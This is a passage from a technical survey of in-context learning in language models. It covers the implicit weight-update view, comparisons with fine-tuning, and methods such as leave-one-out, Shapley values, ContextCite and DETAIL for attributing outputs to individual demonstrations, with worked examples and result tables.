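Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, drop the assumption of linear attention. They look at the feed-forward network that follows an attention layer, which begins by multiplying the attention output by a weight matrix *W*. Let *a* be the attention output for the query without demonstrations and *a* + *δ* the output with them. They ask which change to *W* would have the same effect as the demonstrations, so that

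$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta)$$

The smallest change that does this is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

This matrix has rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. It does not change *W*'s output for any input at right angles to *a*.

With single numbers instead of matrices, suppose the weight is 3 and the demonstrations raise the attention output from 2 to 4. The result is 3 × 4 = 12. Without demonstrations, a weight of 6 would give the same result, since 6 × 2 = 12. The formula gives the required increase in the weight as (3 × 2) × 2 / 4 = 3.

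The identity holds exactly for softmax attention, and Dherin and colleagues extend it to several layers. In a ten-layer transformer, the outputs with the demonstrations matched those with the altered weights to about one part in a million. The identity is useful as a description because it connects demonstrations with methods that edit a model's knowledge through rank-1 changes to its weights. For standard transformers, the full formula includes an added vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to function vectors.

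But the identity doesn't show that the model is learning. It holds even for an untrained network and for a prompt of random words, as long as *a* isn't zero. It also gives a different weight change for each query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. If another query raised the attention output from 1 to 4, the weight would have to be 12 instead of 6.

Dherin and colleagues also write the changes that accumulate with each token of context as steps of gradient descent. This form adds little, because any change can be written that way. For example, a change in a weight *w* from 3 to 6 is one step with a learning rate of 1 on the loss −3*w*. The slope of this loss is −3, and gradient descent subtracts the slope, so the step adds 3. The loss was chosen to fit the change. It has no minimum, since it keeps falling as *w* grows, and the next token gets a different loss.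 Dherin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 revision that the gradient-descent form follows from the algebra.

Evidence that the implicit weight changes serve a purpose comes from regression. With linear attention and suitable weights, the implicit change is one step of gradient descent on the squared error, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In a trained transformer, the implicit changes and fine-tuning on the same examples lowered the error on new queries in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. An untrained network would also satisfy the identity, but there would be no reason to expect its error to fall.

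They also tried to replace the separate changes for each query with one fixed change, which they fitted to up to 100 queries in a single-layer transformer. The more queries they used, the better the change reproduced the model's answers to new ones. This suggests that the demonstrations can have approximately the same effect for all queries, at least on simple regression problems.

### Comparisons with fine-tuning in 2026

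*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more closely matched comparison, mainly on Llama3-8B. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line divided the possible pairs into two classes, labelled "Baz" and "Rud". The prompted and fine-tuned models received the same examples in the same order, up to 200 per class.

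Accuracy rose at a similar rate with both methods, but the models made different mistakes. With demonstrations, the model tended to give the same label to inputs that shared a number with an earlier example. It also favoured a diagonal boundary, as if the task were to say which number was larger. It placed a 30-degree boundary at a steeper angle and a 60-degree boundary at a shallower one. Fine-tuning produced a weaker bias towards the diagonal.

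The order of the labels could also make the prompted model ignore the numbers. When the labels strictly alternated and the last one was class 2, the model continued the alternation and put every query in class 1, even if the prompt contained the same input labelled class 2. Sequential gradient descent would instead bias predictions towards the last label. The same behaviour could explain Guo and Yuan's results for Llama-3 with alternating labels. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect on accuracy.

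The internal states also differed. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the states had collapsed into two groups, one for each class. With demonstrations in the prompt instead, the states kept more information about individual inputs in every layer. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast. Confavreux and colleagues don't show that the differences in states cause the differences in answers.

They conclude that the prompted model probably uses its prior knowledge to infer the task and does not literally run gradient descent. The results support this if gradient descent means fine-tuning the language model. But a small model inside the activations could still learn by gradient descent from representations that already emphasise which number is larger, and it might then show the same pull towards the diagonal. The continued alternation is harder to explain this way, because the model no longer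 used the inputs.

Knowledge from training can complicate comparisons on ordinary text too, since the model may already have seen the test questions. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial formal languages. In its experiments, larger models had no clear advantage over smaller ones when each was fine-tuned to its best performance.

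Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure the value of context and fine-tuning in the same unit, the number of bits saved on new queries. A model saves one bit when it doubles the probability of the correct answer, for example from 0.25 to 0.5. They prove that the average saving from either method has three parts:

$$\text{saving} = \text{information stored about the query} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

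Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations about the output. Even demonstrations with random labels can provide it. Decoding loss is what the model loses by not making the best use of the information it has stored.

In experiments on GPT-2, Chlon and Huang used fine-tuning to show that the model had a decoding loss of at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token when it read the same data as context. Recovering this loss would make a typical token's probability about 1.3 to 1.5 times as high. They attribute the loss to prior repair that the model did not achieve from context alone. Their equation holds for any prediction algorithm, so two methods could save the same number of bits while working differently.

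## Crediting an output to particular examples

Attribution assigns each demonstration a share of the credit for an output. Most methods define this share by how the output would change without the demonstration. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.75, and this falls to 0.60 when an experimenter removes the "Beautiful film" demonstration. By this definition, the demonstration contributed 0.15. Activation patching also compares two runs of a model, but it tests the model's components rather than parts of the prompt.

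*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution instead looks for sources that support the truth of an answer. A bad review wrongly labelled "Positive" could make a model more likely to answer "Positive" for "Amazing", just by showing it the label word. The review would then contribute to a correct answer without supporting it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that misreads a passage and states something false. No passage supports the statement, but contributive attribution can find the one the model misread.

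The score also depends on what the experimenter measures, such as the probability of one label for one query, the log-probability of a written answer, or accuracy over hundreds of queries. A demonstration that raises average accuracy can still push the model towards a wrong answer on a particular query.

### Deleting, replacing and masking

Deleting a demonstration tests what the model would do with a shorter prompt. The deletion also shifts everything after the demonstration and changes the mix of labels, so part of the measured effect may come from majority label bias or recency bias.

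Replacing a demonstration keeps the length of the list the same, but the result depends on the replacement. Swapping one positive review for another tests what was special about the original. Keeping the review but reversing its label tests only the effect of the label. Placeholder text can be so unusual that it has an effect of its own.

Masking leaves the text in the prompt but stops other positions from attending to it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that masking a token in every layer and head is equivalent to deleting it while keeping the other tokens' positions fixed. Masking it only from the query is a narrower test, because Bai and colleagues found that the query can still pick up information that other positions have stored.

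### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of the answer when the prompt contains the set of demonstrations *S*, and let *N* be the full set of *n* demonstrations. The leave-one-out score of demonstration *i* is

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, considers smaller sets as well. Imagine adding the demonstrations one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change it causes when it arrives. The Shapley value is its average credit over all orders of arrival. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which applies it to the claims in a model's reasoning, gives the standard formula:

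$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

Suppose the probability of "Positive" is 0.50 without demonstrations. Demonstrations A and B are duplicates, and either one raises the probability to 0.70, but adding the second has no further effect. Demonstration C lowers it by 0.10 whatever else is in the prompt. With all three, the probability is 0.60. Removing either A or B leaves it at 0.60 because the other is still there. Removing C raises it to 0.70. The leave-one-out scores for A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and −0.10.

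For the Shapley values, there are six possible orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B (3 orders) | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
| B before A (3 orders) | 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.10, which is the total effect of the three demonstrations (0.60 − 0.50). The leave-one-out scores add up to −0.10, as if the demonstrations had made "Positive" less likely. But A's leave-one-out score correctly shows that removing A alone would change nothing, while a reader might conclude otherwise from its Shapley value of 0.10. Leave-one-out is therefore better for choosing one demonstration to cut, and the Shapley value is better for dividing the credit.

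Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. If two demonstrations raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.70 only when both are present, removing either one lowers it by the full 0.20. Their leave-one-out scores add up to 0.40, twice the actual effect, while their Shapley values are 0.10 each.

Recent work on related problems mostly favours Shapley values. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) assigns credit to a model's repeated attempts at a problem, using a score that grows with the logarithm of the number of identical attempts. With four identical attempts and suitable units, each has a Shapley value of 0.40 but a leave-one-out score of 0.22. *SkillShapley* (2026) scored blocks of instructions for AI agents on three tasks. Removing the blocks with the highest Shapley values reduced performance faster than removing those with the highest leave-one-out scores. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026)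 found leave-one-out a reasonable choice when computation is limited, but less accurate and less robust.

The main drawback of Shapley values is how much computation they require. Leave-one-out needs one extra run of the model for each demonstration. *TokenShapley* (2025) notes that an exact Shapley value requires running the model on every possible subset of the demonstrations, which is 8 runs for three demonstrations and 1,048,576 for twenty.

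### Scores that depend on order

Both formulas assume that a set of demonstrations has a single value, but the value changes with their order. A leave-one-out score therefore applies only to the order tested. If the model has a recency bias, C might lower the probability by 0.10 when it comes last in the prompt and by almost nothing when it comes first.

Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, measured how an example's influence depends on its position, using OPT-6.7B and four examples per prompt. They tested every order and estimated a separate score for each example in each position. The scores were larger and more spread out in later positions, and the average size of the effect was about two percentage points greater in the last position than in the first.

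For Shapley values, an experimenter can keep the demonstrations in their original order in every subset, or average over different orders. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *DemoShapley*, chose to average. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw some demonstrations from a pool and shuffle them.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on a set of labelled queries with no demonstrations.
3. Add the demonstrations to the end of the prompt one at a time, and measure accuracy after each.
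4. Credit each change in accuracy to the demonstration just added.
5. Repeat with new draws, and average the credits.

Xie, Luo and colleagues say that the method averages out the effects of position, but it does so only partly. It varies the number of earlier demonstrations but always measures a demonstration's effect when that demonstration is the last one before the query. If the model favours recent answers, this could exaggerate every score.

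The published algorithm also departs from the Shapley value by updating a score only when the change in accuracy is larger than a threshold. It skips smaller changes instead of counting them as zero. In the example with A, B and C, A's average would include its three credits of 0.20 but not its three zeros. A and B would each score 0.20, and the three scores would add up to 0.30 instead of 0.10.

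### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, estimates the effects of many parts of a prompt together. They designed it for documents and usually treated each sentence as a separate source, but a source could also be a demonstration:

1. Generate the model's response with the full prompt.
2. Make random versions of the prompt, keeping each source with probability 1/2.
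3. For each version, calculate the probability *p* that the model would give the original response.
4. Convert *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a straight line can't stay between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sources are present, and use its coefficients as the scores.

The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

$$\sum_j \Bigl(\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} - b - \sum_i w_i s_{ji}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

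Here $s_{ji}$ is 1 if version *j* contains source *i* and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the score of source *i*, and *b* is a constant. The penalty sets many scores to exactly zero, which makes the method efficient when only a few sources matter. In one example, 32 random versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the response.

This method is less suited to prompts with a few demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, leave-one-out needs only eight extra runs, and most of the demonstrations may matter. Random deletion can also remove every demonstration of one class. With two positive and two negative demonstrations, six of the 16 possible subsets contain only one label. Liu's experiments suggest that a model may then repeat that label regardless of the query, and a sum of separate effects can't represent that behavior.

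Duplicates cause a similar problem. A linear model fitted without the penalty to the probabilities of all eight subsets of A, B and C gives scores of 0.10, 0.10 and −0.10, the same as the Shapley values. But its prediction is wrong by 0.05 for every subset. For example, it predicts 0.75 for A and B together, when the true value is 0.70.

With more copies, the scores themselves become inaccurate. Suppose ten identical demonstrations have the same effect as one. Each copy then matters only when the other nine are missing, which happens in 1 of 512 random deletions, so its fitted score would be about 0.0004, compared with a Shapley value of 0.02. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that the linear model might fail when many sources contain the same information. They recommend leaving a few random deletions out of the fit and using them to check the model's predictions.

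### Influence from many sampled prompts

Nguyen and Wong wanted to know which examples in a large pool tend to make good demonstrations. They sampled many prompts from a pool of 400 labelled examples and measured each prompt's accuracy on 200 other queries. The influence of an example is the average accuracy of the prompts that contain it minus the average accuracy of those that don't:

$$I(x) = \operatorname{mean}\{a(S) : x \in S\} - \operatorname{mean}\{a(S) : x \notin S\}$$

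where *a*(*S*) is the accuracy with the demonstrations in *S*. If two prompts with an example score 72% and 68%, and two without it score 66% and 62%, its influence is 70 − 64 = 6 percentage points. Real estimates need many more prompts, so that differences between the other demonstrations average out. Each example appeared in at least 30 prompts on average. With 40 demonstrations per prompt, this would take 300 prompts, or 60,000 runs of the model on the 200 queries.

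Nguyen and Wong also balanced the labels in each prompt so majority label bias wouldn't distort the scores. They tested models with 6 to 30 billion weights on nine tasks. Choosing the most influential examples gave the best average rank among seven selection methods, just ahead of a linear model fitted to the same prompts. The linear model also predicted the accuracy of new combinations of examples well.

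The benefit varied greatly across models and tasks. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, LLaMA-13B scored 16.3 points higher with examples from the top fifth by influence than with examples from the bottom fifth. But across the 36 combinations of model and task in Nguyen and Wong's table, the average gap was only 2.7 points, and the bottom fifth did better in six combinations. The influence scores were also less useful for prompts with only a few examples, because Nguyen and Wong had measured influence in prompts with as many examples as would fit.

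An example's influence depends on the model. Nguyen and Wong compared seven models and found that the best and worst examples rarely matched across models, although they matched more often within a model family. An influence score also measures an example's average effect over many queries, so it doesn't show which examples led the model to a particular answer.

### DETAIL and the internal regression

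*DETAIL* (2024) starts from the gradient-descent account of in-context learning. It assumes that the model fits a small regression to the demonstrations inside its activations, and it estimates how each one affects that regression. This takes only one run of the language model:

1. Run the prompt and save a middle-layer state for each demonstration, at the last token before the label. Save the corresponding state for the query.
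2. Compress the states with a random projection, for example from 4,096 numbers to 1,000.
3. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the labels from the states.
4. Use an influence function to estimate how the error on the query would change if one demonstration counted slightly more.

An influence function replaces refitting with a calculation based on slopes. Let $m_i$ be the state of demonstration *i*, $y_i$ its label as a number, *β* the regression coefficients and *λ* the ridge penalty. The slope of the loss for demonstration *i* is, up to a constant factor,

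$$g_i = (m_i \cdot \beta - y_i)\,m_i + \lambda\beta$$

The DETAIL score for its influence on query *q* is then

$$I(q, i) = n\, g_q^{\top} (K + \lambda I)^{-1} g_i, \qquad K = \sum_j m_j m_j^{\top}$$

where *n* is the number of demonstrations and the *I* in the brackets is the identity matrix. A positive score means that the demonstration helps the regression predict the query's correct label, which the formula needs as an input.

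Suppose three demonstrations all have state 1. Two have the correct label, 1, and the third has the wrong label, −1. With almost no penalty, the regression predicts the average label, 1/3. Its errors are −2/3 on each correct demonstration and 4/3 on the wrong one. For a query with state 1 and label 1, the error is also −2/3. The scores are 4/9 for each correct demonstration and −8/9 for the wrong one, so the method identifies the harmful label.

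DETAIL also calculates a self-influence score for each demonstration by treating it as the query. In the example, this score is the squared error, which is 4/9 for each correct demonstration and 16/9 for the wrong one. A high score means that a demonstration's label doesn't fit with the others, so the score is useful for finding mistakes.

The tests used Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-13b with unrelated labels, the letters "A" to "E". Removing or mislabelling demonstrations with high scores lowered accuracy faster than doing the same to those with low scores. In another test, prompts had 20 demonstrations, five of them mislabelled, and the researchers removed the ten that a method ranked lowest. Vicuna's accuracy was then:

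| Task | Random removal | Integrated gradients | DETAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 65.4% | 65.8% | 74.7% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 46.9% | 45.8% | 60.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 45.7% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| AG News (four topics) | 37.9% | 35.1% | 41.2% |

DETAIL took 5 to 10 seconds, while integrated gradients took 458 to 1,208 seconds. The gains over random removal are clear on three of the tasks, but the accuracies are low, considering that guessing would give 50% on either film-review task.

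Vicuna's scores also helped choose demonstrations for a different model, GPT-3.5. Using them to pick ten demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 17.9 points over a random choice. Reordering demonstrations by their self-influence helped less, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2 to 3 points when three demonstrations were mislabelled and making almost no difference when all the labels were correct.

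These results don't confirm that language models run a regression. The researchers fit the regression themselves, and it could work well on any states that place similar reviews close together. A model that copied labels by similarity would also have such states.

Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, tested a related assumption by comparing the effect of putting an example in the prompt with a gradient-based estimate of the effect of training on it, for thousands of examples. When the examples and test questions were both instructions from the same dataset, the rank correlation was 0.73 for Pythia-1b and 0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B. When the examples came from other kinds of task or from ordinary text, it was 0.07 to 0.21. The higher figures are more relevant to demonstrations, which normally come from the same task as the query. But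 the estimate concerns training the whole language model, whereas DETAIL assumes a small regression inside it.

### DETAIL on tabular models

A later comparison was much less favourable to DETAIL. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on tabular models, transformers that receive labelled rows of data and predict the label of a new row. It used 38 datasets with up to 4,096 demonstrations each. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the leave-one-out ranking, and a score for detecting demonstrations with corrupted labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

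| Method | TabDPT: agreement | TabDPT: detection | TabICL: agreement | TabICL: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | | 0.90 | | 0.80 |
| DemoShapley | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| DETAIL | −0.06 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.37 |
| TICDA | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

DETAIL's scores were almost unrelated to the effects of deleting examples, and it detected errors less well than chance. However, TICDA also fits a ridge regression to internal states and applies an influence function, using a very similar formula. Using a regression may therefore be sound, and DETAIL may have failed more because of choices such as the penalty or how it represents labels.

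TICDA also agrees less closely with leave-one-out when it is used to credit a particular output. The 0.67 agreement on TabICL is for self-influence. When Benihaddadene and colleagues scored demonstrations by their influence on other queries, agreement fell to 0.33.

TICDA also assumes that removing one demonstration leaves the internal states of the others unchanged. With 4,096 demonstrations, the states changed by only about 0.5%. The assumption would be much less safe for a language model given only four demonstrations.

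### Attention and gradient scores

Attention weights seem to offer a way to measure a demonstration's responsibility for a response with little extra computation, because the model already calculates them. The simplest score adds up the attention weights from the response to a demonstration, averaged over all heads and layers. In tests by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, this score worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

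Attention weights don't show what information a head takes from a demonstration, so a demonstration with a large weight can have little effect on the answer. Because the weights are never negative, their average also can't show that a demonstration made the answer less likely.

Gradient scores measure how much the log-probability of the answer would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. A common version adds up the absolute values of these gradients over a demonstration's tokens, so it also can't show whether the demonstration helped or hurt. It requires one backward pass through the network, the same calculation used to find gradients during training.

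The effect of a small change can be a poor guide to the effect of a deletion. Suppose a demonstration gets 100 times as much weight in an attention head as everything else combined, so its share of the attention is 100/101, or 0.99. Halving its weight reduces the share only to 50/51, or 0.98. If we extrapolate from the slope at the original weight, we would expect removing the demonstration to lower the share by about 0.01, but removing it lowers the share from 0.99 to 0.

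Liaw and colleagues address this by also estimating how the slopes change. Instead of deleting sources, they give each one a masking weight that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (masked). One backward pass gives all the slopes at 0. They then use tests in random directions to estimate the curvature and higher-order terms, and directly measure the few sources whose estimates are least certain. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of tests needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

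They tried the method only on Llama-3.2-1B, with one question and 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. They note that measuring every leave-one-out value directly may be faster for a prompt this short. Because the method estimates leave-one-out scores, even perfect estimates would give A and B no credit.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, kept the attention weights but learned how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives source *i* the score

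$$w_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, A_{h,i}$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that the response pays to the source through head *h*, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient. Since a coefficient can be negative, so can a score.

To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, masked random parts of each 32 times, and measured how the probability of the response changed. They chose the coefficients that best predicted those changes. This took about 64,000 runs of the model, the same as applying ContextCite to 2,000 responses with 32 runs each. After that, scoring a new response took less than half as long as a single run.

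AT2 clearly beat average attention and gradients on three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, and it did about as well as linear models fitted separately to each response. It worked almost as well when trained on a general dataset instead of examples from the task itself. The sources were words and sentences from documents or from the model's own reasoning, so the same coefficients may not suit lists of labelled demonstrations.

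### Testing the scores

A common test removes the highest-ranked parts of a prompt and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. The result can depend on how many parts the experimenter removes. Suppose the prompt with A, B and C also has a demonstration D that adds 0.05. Leave-one-out ranks D first, because A and B each score zero, and removing D lowers the probability by 0.05. A and B have the highest Shapley values, but removing only one of them changes nothing. If the experimenter removes two demonstrations, taking out A and B lowers the probability by 0.20, while taking out the top two by leave-one-out, D and one of the duplicates, lowers it by only 0.05.

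In tests on language models, Xie, Luo and colleagues removed the five lowest-scoring demonstrations from a set of ten. Llama 3 then detected toxic text with 82.3% accuracy when DemoShapley ranked the demonstrations and 74.6% when leave-one-out did. In predicting people's income, leave-one-out did slightly better, at 74.5% to DemoShapley's 72.3%.

Another test checks whether the scores predict the effects of new deletions. The experimenter removes random groups of sources, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the sources that remain, and compares the predicted ranking of the results with the real one. ContextCite did well when the sources were sentences, but its scores were less accurate when they were individual words, perhaps because words depend more on one another. This test covers the whole set of scores, but it favours methods like ContextCite that are fitted to the same kind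 of random deletions.

Researchers also corrupt some labels and check whether the method finds them. Xie, Luo and colleagues changed 10 labels in a pool of 100 examples. The table shows how many of the 10 were among the 20 examples with the lowest scores, where chance would give 2:

| Method | GPT-3.5, toxic text | GPT-3.5, income | GPT-J, toxic text | GPT-J, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemoShapley | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
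| Influence (Nguyen and Wong) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Leave-one-out was usually better than chance here and did well on the tabular models, but it was close to chance in the tests in *DETAIL*. Those tests measured the effect of removing a demonstration on only one query per prompt. A demonstration wrongly labelled "Positive" can help the model answer a positive query, so its leave-one-out score for that query may be high.

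Finding corrupted labels tests data quality more than attribution. Min and colleagues found that wrong labels often do little harm. If a wrong label has no effect on the answer, an accurate attribution method should give it a score near zero, even though this would make the method look worse at finding errors.

The methods also differ in cost and in the access they require. For one query and 20 demonstrations, the approximate requirements are:

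| Method | Work after the original run | What the user must be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 20 runs | Probabilities |
| Exact Shapley values | About a million runs | Probabilities |
| ContextCite | 32 or more runs | Probabilities |
| Gradient size | One backward pass | Internal slopes |
| DETAIL | A regression on saved states | Internal states |
| AT2 | Less than half a run, after about 64,000 for training | Attention weights |

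Leave-one-out is practical for a short prompt, and a few extra runs that remove similar demonstrations together can reveal duplicates that it misses. Methods that use a model's internals are faster, but users of most commercial models can't apply them directly. They would have to calculate scores on an open model and hope the scores transfer, as DETAIL's did from Vicuna to GPT-3.5.
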